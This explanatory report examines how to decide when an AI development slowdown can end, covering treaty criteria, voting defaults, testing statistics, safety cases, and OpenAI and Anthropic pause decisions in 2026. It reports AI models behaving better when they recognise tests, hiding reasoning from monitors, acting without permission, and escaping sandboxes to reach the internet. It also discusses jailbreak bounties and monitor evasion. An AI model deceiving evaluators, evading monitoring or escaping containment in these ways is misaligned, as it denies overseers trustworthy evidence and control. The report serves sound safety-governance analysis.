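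The best condition depends on how much weight each test gets. Finke gives no numerical scores, but his ratings of low, medium and high can be converted to 1, 2 and 3. If all four tests count equally, the deadline wins with 9 points against 8 for preparedness. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order, preparedness wins by 23 to 19. His ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that feared AI less would have more reason to choose the deadline.

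### Who could find the conditions satisfied

The most detailed draft treaty has no deadline and relies on criteria. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, for decades if necessary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks such AI would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. They name four conditions that governments might require before lifting the restrictions, but leave open whether all four would be necessary.

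One criterion for ending the halt is a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems for years. A panel of scientists could review that record, but many of the people best able to do so would have a stake in the answer because they work for companies that want to resume or for institutes that argued for the halt. The panel would also have to decide how much the record proves, since researchers working under the treaty would have studied weaker models than the ones in question.

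Scher and colleagues also want an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work. A survey could measure this, but someone has to choose whom to ask. Imagine that 150 of 200 researchers (75%) trust a method, including 76 of the 80 who work for AI companies. Among the other 120, 74 trust it, or about 62%. If consensus means two-thirds, the condition is met only if company researchers are counted. Finke would like such a survey in the United States and China, but expects that today it would show many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

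The condition of strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI requires different judges. Intelligence services and inspectors are the most likely to know about smuggled chips or stolen models, but much of what they know is secret, so other countries would have to take their word for it. Public counts of incidents could help, though someone would still have to decide how low the number must fall. One database Finke cites recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors.

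The last condition is an internationally monitored global AI project that proceeds "with due caution". Everyone could see whether governments had founded it, but judging its caution would require access to its work. Finke points out that if a particular country has to take part, that country can keep the restrictions in force by staying out. The project would also need its own rule for when to go further, so this condition partly leaves the decision to another body.

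Governments may also want progress on unemployment or the concentration of power before ending a slowdown, according to Scher and colleagues. Statisticians can count the unemployed, but how many are too many is a political decision. Scher and colleagues also quote a 2025 public statement whose signatories want superintelligence prohibited until there is both a broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The second condition would also need a political decision, through a parliament or a referendum, because scientists cannot certify the public's consent.

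### When the judge is divided

With criteria this open to dispute, a judge may well fail to reach a decision. The slowdown would then end or continue by default, depending on whether the rules require a decision to renew it or a decision to lift it.

Some commitments expire unless they are extended, and others continue unless someone ends them. Anthropic's delay ends in January unless the company extends it. START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals, was to last 15 years unless they agreed to extend it. The Washington Naval Treaty was to continue past its minimum term unless a member gave two years' notice of ending it. If a treaty has no clause on ending, international law generally requires every party's consent to end it.

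The default can decide the outcome. In a council of nine where every member votes, a motion needs five votes under a simple majority rule and six under a two-thirds rule. The motion is to renew the slowdown if it lapses by default, or to lift it if it continues by default. A five-to-four split therefore leaves the default in place under the two-thirds rule, whichever side has five votes, while under a simple majority the larger side wins regardless of the default.

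| Members' views | Votes needed | Lapses unless renewed | Continues unless lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for keeping it, 4 for ending it | 5 | Continues | Continues |
| 5 for keeping it, 4 for ending it | 6 | Ends | Continues |
| 5 for ending it, 4 for keeping it | 5 | Ends | Ends |
| 5 for ending it, 4 for keeping it | 6 | Ends | Continues |

Under the simple majority rule, the five get what they want whichever default applies. Under the two-thirds rule, neither side can pass a motion, so the default takes effect even when only four members favour it. A two-thirds rule is often proposed as a safeguard against rash decisions, but here it guards only against rash decisions to depart from the default. If the slowdown lapses by default, the rule makes continuing it harder.

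Even a simple majority rule can fail to produce a decision if a member is undecided. Suppose four members of a nine-member panel want to keep the slowdown, four want to end it, and the ninth finds the evidence too weak to vote either way. No motion gets five votes, so the default outcome applies again. This is likely, since the evidence will often be weak.

Scher and colleagues use both defaults in one draft agreement. It has unlimited duration, and the United States and China, the first members of its governing council, would both have to agree to any change, so either could keep the limits in place. In an emergency, however, the head of the agreement's technical body could tighten the limits at once. That change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, so either country could let the tighter limits lapse by withholding its approval.

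### Who has to prove what

The default applies when members disagree, while the burden of proof affects how each member votes when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a council has decided that development may resume if the yearly risk of catastrophe would be below 3%, and credible estimates run from 1% to 8%. Nobody can show whether the risk is above or below 3%. The slowdown therefore continues if the burden of proof is on those who want to resume development, and ends if it is on those who want to keep the slowdown.

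The campaign group PauseAI puts the burden of proof on those who want to resume. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes a pause that has no set length and lasts until there is broad agreement that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. The best argument for this is that a council that keeps a slowdown too long can lift it at the next meeting, but may be unable to reverse a catastrophe caused by ending it too early. Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how hard alignment will be, so they would prepare for a long halt, which governments could cut short if the problem proved easy.

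Putting the burden of proof on companies also makes practical sense because they hold most of the evidence about their models. If others had to prove that a model was dangerous, a company could help its own case by running fewer tests. OpenAI accepts the burden in principle, since its proposal requires developers to demonstrate safeguards before they pass each threshold. It also says that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

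A slowdown becomes a ban if nobody can prove that the condition for ending it has been met. PauseAI gives two versions of its condition, the broad agreement already mentioned and the possibility of building "provably safe AI". The second is far more demanding, and Finke observes that many people in AI development consider it unattainable. If they are right, a government that adopted it would have banned frontier AI without deciding to. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *is pausing ai possible* doubts that the alignment problem has a well-defined end point, and thinks anyone who argues for a pause should state the conditions for resuming.

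PauseAI acknowledges part of this danger. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worries that fear of AI could make the whole field taboo or illegal. People would then lose its benefits, including any help against other threats to humanity's survival. PauseAI's answer is to state clearly when development should resume. But a clear condition doesn't help if nobody can meet it. For example, building nuclear power plants has long been legal in the United States, yet nuclear capacity there has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements.

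The objection also weakens the claim that an overlong slowdown is easy to correct. If a nine-member council needs a two-thirds vote to end a slowdown that otherwise continues, the same four members can block that decision at every meeting.

The burden of proof can reasonably lie with those who want to resume, provided that they can meet it. The condition should therefore set a tolerable level of risk, such as the 3% in the example, rather than require proof of safety. Whoever writes it should also describe beforehand what evidence would satisfy it. If its supporters cannot describe any such evidence, they are proposing a ban and should defend it as one.

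### Relaxing in steps

Relaxing a slowdown in small steps requires less proof at each step than ending it completely. Finke envisages raising the compute cap in steps. After the cap goes from 100 units to 200, researchers can study the new models before anyone decides about 400. PauseAI would likewise let authorities approve some training runs during a pause so that people could learn from larger systems. Under OpenAI's proposal, the limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow, although the company concedes that interpreting the standards will take some judgment.

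Amodei's version of a slowdown is gradual too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that he wants companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Someone would have to decide how much time is adequate for each new model, but nobody would have to declare on a particular day that the danger was over.

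Lifting a limit in steps also makes the resulting jump in computing power less sudden. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose, who warned that hardware would keep improving during a pause. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows sixteenfold in ten years. If a ten-year pause ended overnight, developers could use all of that increase at once. If the authorities instead doubled the cap once a year, the same increase would take four years. PauseAI's own solution is to pause the relevant hardware research as well.

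But more steps require more findings, and each can be wrong. If a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly approving each of ten steps, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval is about 40%. A mistake on a small step may do little damage, but only if the judge can reverse it. Scher and colleagues warn that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments would also have to control how people run it. The danger also may not grow in proportion to the size of the step. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear within a narrow range of perplexity scores and doesn't know what they will be. Before each increase, the judge therefore needs to know how the developer would contain the new model if it turned out more dangerous than expected.

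A compute cap also weakens without any vote as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. To hold ability steady, a deadlocked council would have to cut its cap by two-thirds every year, and each cut would need votes it cannot get. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods. Without such restrictions, the slowdown would weaken each year even under a rule that it continues unless lifted.

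## Measuring whether safety research has progressed far enough

One success is enough to show that a model has an ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, however many earlier attempts failed. Showing that a model is safe takes much more evidence, because a safe model must fail only rarely, even in situations nobody has tested, and no single result can establish that. A judge who is asked to end a slowdown therefore has to rely largely on tests in which nothing went wrong, and needs a great many of them to prove much.

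### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails at each task with probability *p*, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that it completes *n* tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An unsafe model can get through a test by luck, so the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

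p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. At that rate, a service that handles a million tasks a day could still fail a thousand times a day. To lower that limit to one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure among 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.16%. Developers will usually want to repair the fault and continue the count, but the repaired model is a different model, so strictly the count restarts at zero.

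Even these figures are too optimistic, because real trials are rarely independent. A tester might write 30 situations and reword each a hundred times. If the model reacts to the situation and not the wording, the tester has effectively run only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%. Testing several models doesn't solve this. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public contest in which attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, which suggests that the models share weaknesses.

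The formula also assumes that tasks arrive at random, but an attacker searches for an input that works and then reuses it. A flaw that ordinary users would hit once in ten million requests becomes a serious problem when somebody publishes it.

The worst difficulty for an end condition is that the next model differs from the one people tested. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, ready for release within a month. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the successor did worse on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and more often acted without asking permission. OpenAI withheld it. A judge who had approved GPT-6.1 Astra based on its predecessor's record would have been wrong.

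### Expert consensus and lists of solved problems

Instead of relying on statistics, a judge could look for expert consensus, meaning that a specified share of a specified group of experts agrees that a method works. Anyone can recount the answers, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks when the experts all rely on the same results. If 150 researchers trust a method because of one company's published tests, a flaw in those tests would mislead all 150. The company could also win their agreement by publishing only its good results. The judge could guard against some of this by asking the experts to predict the results of upcoming tests and giving less weight to those who are often wrong.

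A list of solved problems is less objective than it looks. Alignment researchers usually show that they have solved a problem by scoring well on a test, so whoever designs the test largely decides what "solved" means. Finke compares the list to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize, but mathematicians can check a proposed proof line by line.

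AI agents can score well on a research problem without solving it. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude agents scored 97%, but the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. A treaty that set a pass mark of 90% for that problem would still have counted it as solved. People had also supplied the scoring rules, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents can make progress on problems that nobody knows how to score well, such as determining whether a model is hiding its aims.

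Automated research also makes it more likely that a useless method will pass a test by luck. If each useless method has a 1% chance of passing and agents try 300 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The Claude agents' work cost about $22 an hour in compute, so hundreds of attempts are affordable. The usual protection is a final test that the researchers have never seen, which the judge runs once on a full-size model. A company that fails would need a new test for a second try.

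### Adversarial testing

In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, people try to make a system misbehave. This method accounts for attackers directly because the testers adapt as attackers would. Finke's main example is a test in which well-paid testers tried to get harmful answers from a protected model. He attributes the test to Zou and colleagues, but his reference leads to *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues.

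Sharma and colleagues wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on nearly every question in a field. They used separate AI filters to check users' questions and the model's answers. They invited 405 people to a bounty programme and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

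No tester got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unprotected model's, no tester got more than six answers. Finke counts this as significant progress but adds that testers extracted harmful material in many cases. In a later public challenge, several people got past the defence on all ten questions within five days.

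The test could serve as a condition for relaxing a slowdown. Finke suggests requiring a model above a set capability level to pass a similar test without producing any harmful output. The protected model in Anthropic's test would have failed, since it gave up some harmful information. A fixed number of testing hours is also small compared with real use. If a million people each used a model for ten minutes a day, their combined use would pass 4,720 hours in about 41 minutes. Most of them would not be attacking it, but the public challenge suggests that opening a system to more people reveals flaws that a smaller group missed.

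Whoever scores the test also has to make choices. One tester's report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The researchers then found that they had installed the filter incorrectly, so that up to 128 more tokens got through after it flagged an answer as harmful. They did not count the report against the filter. That is fair in a study of filters, but a judge deciding whether the whole system is safe should count it, because a real user would have received the information.

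A developer could also pass by making its model refuse almost everything. The version that the testers attacked refused a large number of harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues later built one that raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points, though it required about 24% more compute to run the model. The pass mark therefore needs to limit refusals by the same version that the testers attack.

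Outsiders can run this kind of test if they get access. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a successor to the 2025 paper, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank testers from the UK and US governments and the non-profit FAR.AI for attacking versions of the newer defence.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a larger contest with much worse results. Over a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for example by leaking private data. They attacked 22 models in 44 invented workplaces and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model broke its rules under repeated attack, and larger or more capable models were not consistently harder to break. If that pattern still holds, a judge can't expect that making models more capable will also make them resist these attacks.

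### Interpretability and mathematical guarantees

Both approaches could in principle cover untested situations. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals. Many researchers look for "features", patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to concepts, such as a city or a lie. Finke suggests a judge could require a capable model whose outputs researchers can explain through a complete set of understandable features. He adds that nobody has agreed on a precise version of this test.

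The main difficulty would be the word "complete." If a model rarely deceives anyone, researchers could explain 98% of what it computes and easily miss the part responsible for the deception. A developer could also give features plausible but wrong names. An outsider can check a name by strengthening or suppressing the feature and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted, but this requires access to the model itself. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has agreed to let interpretability researchers from the company Goodfire work with its models' internals. Their main task is to monitor and debug training runs, which is far more modest than explaining a whole model.

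Mathematical guarantees would set the highest standard. In a plan by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that Finke describes, researchers would extract the algorithm a neural network has learned, then rewrite it as a program with a proof that it meets a safety requirement. The standard would be met if a proof-checking program accepted the proof. Anyone with a computer, including a rival government, could repeat the check, so this would be the easiest of the candidate standards to verify.

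A mathematical proof can show that an AI system meets a stated requirement, but the requirement may not cover every way the system could cause harm. A developer might prove that a program never connects to a forbidden network, and the proof would be valid even if the program persuaded an employee to make the connection. To rule that out, someone would have to describe the employee mathematically too. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world. Proofs seem more useful for parts of the problem, such as showing that the software around a model has no flaw of a certain type.

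### Years without failure

A long record of safe use would be the easiest evidence for the public to understand. To meet this condition, companies would have to run their systems for a set time without a serious failure. A body that received incident reports could check this, though companies could make their record look better by reporting fewer incidents.

Under the 3/n bound, a company would need 300 clean months, or 25 years, to show from its record alone that its risk was below the 1% per month in Lifland and colleagues' illustration. If three companies carried the same risk and a judge pooled their records, they would still need more than eight years, and all of them would have replaced their models many times by then.

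The same arithmetic applies to aviation. To confirm by flying that an aircraft meets the one-in-a-billion limit per flight hour, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion failure-free flight hours, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Engineers instead study how each part can fail and what happens when it does, and use that to argue that the aircraft is safe. The equivalent for AI is the safety case, but it depends on how models behave in tests and what they write while reasoning, and both kinds of evidence have recently become less reliable.

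### When a model recognises the test

In September 2025, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI published the best-known experiment on evaluation awareness. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against deception before acting, and tested it in more than 180 environments across 26 evaluations. These gave it chances to act covertly, for instance by secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on purpose. The share of tests with covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

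The researchers could not rule out that part of this apparent thirtyfold improvement in safety came from the models recognising tests. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers varied this belief, the models acted covertly less often if they believed they were being tested and more often if they did not.

Newer models still show evaluation awareness. Safety testers found that GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested, according to Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

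The 3/n bound gives a rough estimate of how much weaker the evidence from tests is when a model can recognise some of them. Suppose the model always behaves well in tests it recognises, so that only the unrecognised tests show how it would behave in real use. The table gives the result for 3,000 clean tests.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that still count | Highest failure rate in real use (95% confidence) |
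|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | About 10% |
| 100% | 0 | No limit |

At Astra's level of awareness, the tests lose half their value, but a tester could compensate by running twice as many. Past 90% awareness, running enough extra tests quickly becomes impractical, and thezvi thinks future versions of Astra will recognise every test unless OpenAI changes its approach. Even at 50%, the table overstates the tests' value, because a model is probably most likely to recognise scenes that offer it an obvious chance to do something terrible, and a judge needs those tests most.

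OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set levels at which this blocks further training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Such a level could be part of the condition for ending a slowdown, but developers could easily game it. They usually measure awareness by looking for remarks about it in the model's reasoning. Training that discouraged those remarks would lower the measured rate but might not reduce the awareness itself. thezvi says that GPT-6 Astra already recognises some tests without mentioning it.

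Making tests more realistic is a better response. One way is to have the new model respond to real conversations. AI Brief (2026), a news digest, reports that OpenAI tried this with about 1.3 million anonymised conversations and found that models were less likely to notice that they were being evaluated. Rare and dangerous situations are hard to test this way because few real conversations contain them.

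### Whether people can follow a model's reasoning

If a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, its written reasoning may reveal this. That depends on the model's monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

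A judge could measure this by testing a monitor on many records of a model's work, some of which contain misbehaviour the judge already knows about. The pass mark has to limit both missed cases and false alarms. Suppose a million work sessions include 100 in which a model deceives its user. A monitor that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces 95 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in a hundred is real. Reviewers may then stop checking alarms carefully and miss real cases that the monitor flagged.

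The evidence on recent models is discouraging. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote out much less of its reasoning when testers told it that somebody was reading it. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring. This is a decline in how well monitoring works rather than a collapse, but it happened within about two months. thezvi concludes that reading models' reasoning has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most, though he concedes that for now monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage if they also watched the model's actions.

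InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI focused its first capability limit on monitorability because it finds that monitoring gets harder as capabilities grow. If OpenAI is right, the condition would get harder to meet each time a developer moved to a stronger model without better monitoring. That makes monitorability a sensible condition for ending a slowdown, since a developer couldn't meet it just by waiting.

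Developers can ruin this measure without meaning to. If a company penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. The monitor then finds less misbehaviour, and the model looks safer. OpenAI therefore recommends that the automated graders used in training should not see a model's reasoning. Monitoring can't distinguish a model that has learned to hide its reasoning about cheating from one that doesn't cheat, so an outside judge would have to inspect the training records to know whether a company had followed this recommendation.

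### Safety cases

A safety case brings such evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that a safety case must show a system to be "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Someone still has to decide what is acceptable and which contexts count. Anthropic's 2024 sketches of safety cases say that a full one could be hundreds of pages long and should ideally give an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

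An argument is attractive because it can support a low figure with much less testing. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail at once: the model's training, the closed environment it runs in, and the monitor. About 300 tests of each without a failure would show that it fails at most 1% of the time. If the three fail independently, they all fail together at most once in a million times, and the developer would have run 900 tests instead of 3 million to show this.

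The overall risk depends mostly on whether the three safeguards fail independently. If something has a one-in-a-thousand chance of defeating all three at once, the risk is about one in a thousand, however good each safeguard is alone. A capable model might defeat all three, because the same skill could let it recognise tests, find a gap in its environment and write harmless-looking reasoning. The most important part of a safety case is therefore the argument that the safeguards would not all fail for the same reason, and no standard test exists for checking it.

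OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training on tasks that follows pretraining. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

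卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes several protections in the guidelines against a case that is too favourable. Someone outside the group that wrote the case has to look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must answer this report. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the evidence. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability.

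The dissenting report is probably the most useful of these, since the easiest way to game a safety case is to leave something out, but its author works for the same company. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express, so a company could follow all of them and still have no safety case for letting its staff use the finished model to build the next one.

Apollo Research is now testing part of such an argument inside OpenAI. It will assess four claims:

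- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence for the claim about tests, and the claim about reasoning weakens as models' reasoning becomes harder to monitor. The claim about internal use depends on whether monitors caught whatever happened. Apollo can examine the claim about training mostly from data and records, which don't change when a model detects that it is being watched. Finding that claim false would be a strong reason to stop, but even if it is true, the model could still have learned to subvert people without anyone rewarding it on purpose.

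OpenAI said in November that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and that during research it relies heavily on restricting what models can reach. An honest safety case today would therefore rest mostly on people's ability to contain and monitor a model they don't fully trust. Such a case gets weaker as models become more capable, so it can't justify ending a slowdown for good.

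### What known failures reveal about unknown ones

Nearly all these measures record progress on failures that somebody has already thought of. In 2026, OpenAI's staff tried out a model built to work on its own for long periods. It failed in new ways that the company's evaluations had not captured, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the failures into new evaluations and added a monitor that follows a whole session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. But this test can't show how well the safeguards would catch kinds of failure that OpenAI hasn't yet seen.

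There is still a good case that progress on known failures carries over to unknown ones, because many failures share a cause. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a session grew longer, and that training the model to remember them better kept it aligned for longer. Forgotten instructions can cause many kinds of trouble, so this training should also have prevented failures nobody had listed. OpenAI also reports that doing better on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. A judge would want evidence of that link, but this evidence comes from a company reporting on its own product.

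Sharma and colleagues measured a similar effect by testing one of their filters on jailbreak attempts excluded from its training. The model refused more than 95% of them with the filter, compared with 14% without it. Training on known attacks therefore protected against many new ones. However, the new attacks were broadly similar to the known ones, and people in the public challenge later found ways past the defence.

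A company can also use the failures it has already recorded to estimate how many new kinds are still to come. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method, which ecologists now use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures. If a company has recorded 200 failures, and 30 kinds occurred only once, about 15% of its next failures should be of new kinds. If it later has 1,000 failures on record and only 20 kinds that occurred once, the figure is 2%, and the company has reason to think that few surprises remain.

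The estimate counts failures regardless of severity, so the 2% could include a very serious one. It also assumes that the model and its uses stay the same. It would help a judge decide whether people understand current models, but a new model may fail in ways that no earlier model could.

A judge can partly test for that if the slowdown is relaxed in steps. Before each step, the developer would write down which failures it expects from the new model and how often it expects them. OpenAI's work with real conversations suggests that such forecasts are possible. According to AI Brief, the company's predictions of how its models would behave after release were off by a factor of 1.5 in the median case. With an error of that size, a prediction of 10 failures in a million conversations would mean an actual count of about 7 or 15. The method also uncovered a form of cheating before release. A developer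 whose forecasts held through several steps would have earned some trust for the next one. If a new model failed in a way the developer had not predicted, the judge would have a clear reason to keep the limit in place until someone could explain the failure.

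## Developers as their own judges

With no judge for the whole industry, each developer decides for itself whether a model has become too dangerous to develop further and whether its safeguards have caught up. OpenAI and Anthropic did this repeatedly between August and November 2026. The table covers seven of their decisions (RL is reinforcement learning).

| Decision | Who found the condition met | Criterion | Evidence | Who could end it | What outsiders could check |
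|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on Astra work, 7 August | OpenAI | Possible "Critical" cyber ability under its own policy | Internal tests and expert assessments | OpenAI, which approved release by 1 September | Published test results |
| Two-week pause of some RL training, disclosed 18 August | OpenAI | Safeguards must stay ahead of risk | The Hugging Face attack and early Astra results | OpenAI | Its description of the new safeguards |
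| Longer hold on its largest RL run | OpenAI | More evidence of alignment, and stricter security | Smaller training runs and tests | OpenAI, which restarted it on 28 August | The stated reasons for restarting |
| Pause of training for its most capable models, September | OpenAI | Models must stay contained | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI, which resumed on 1 October | A few of the flaws it found |
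| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Alignment good enough for release | Internal alignment tests | OpenAI | Whether the model came out |
| Delay of pretraining from November to January | Anthropic | A higher safety standard, which it set itself | Its own view of its progress | Anthropic | Some of its practices, through METR |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research | Anthropic | The model advances the frontier | Its own assessment | Anthropic; the wait ends by itself | Little without access to internal use |

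In every row, the company that slowed down also decided when it could speed up again.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

Of the seven, the Astra decision came closest to applying a written start condition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

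On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests. It paused any internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

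OpenAI therefore put the burden of proof on the case for continuing. It did not confirm the finding until 1 September, so waiting for confirmation would have left Astra under weaker controls for up to 25 more days.

Even confirming that the criterion had been met took some judgment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model broke out of a hardened browser and, in a hardened operating system, went from an ordinary user account to full control. The criterion requires "many" systems, and one browser and one operating system are not obviously many. OpenAI took the cautious reading and treated the criterion as met, but a company in a greater hurry could have decided that it wasn't, and no outsider could have overruled it.

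The commercially important finding in the same post was that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. On OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt independently had the remaining 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would get past the model's own refusals about half the time. OpenAI has further filters behind the model, so the real risk is lower. Whether it is low enough depends on a judgment about how much harm a successful attack would do, and OpenAI alone made that judgment.

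OpenAI also tested models with traps based on the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after forbidden targets in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. But Astra often detected that it was being tested. Rodriguez says that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

### The run that restarted on 28 August

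On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models it meant to deploy. During the pause, staff attacked and hardened their own research systems and extended monitoring to more of the work. OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it did smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

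OpenAI restarted the large run ten days later, explaining that new safety and security requirements were now in place for the training environment. It also published evidence of alignment, but for Astra rather than the future versions that the restarted run was meant to train. OpenAI may well have had good evidence about those versions from its smaller runs. Readers can't tell from the two posts, because OpenAI gave alignment as a reason for waiting in the first but explained the restart mostly by security in the second.

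The difference matters because better locks don't show that a model is trustworthy, and Astra's good results did not carry over to GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The finding that ended the September pause

In September a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported.

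OpenAI tested whether it was ready by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. At first, the agents escaped their closed environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used, then reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing.

That sentence does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. The second is acceptable only if somebody reacts in time. The word "trivially" is the bigger worry, because how hard a route is depends on who is looking for it, and the training that OpenAI resumed was meant to make its models more capable. A finding like this needs to be repeated as the models improve.

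Outsiders learned of the restart on 23 October, when training had been running for 22 days, twice as long as the pause. On 22 October, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had published a pilot review they did earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

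The easiest result for an outsider to confirm was a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, because Brotli's maintainers published a record of it and released a fix. But knowing that OpenAI's agents found a real bug doesn't help much in judging whether 1 October was the right day to resume.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day rule

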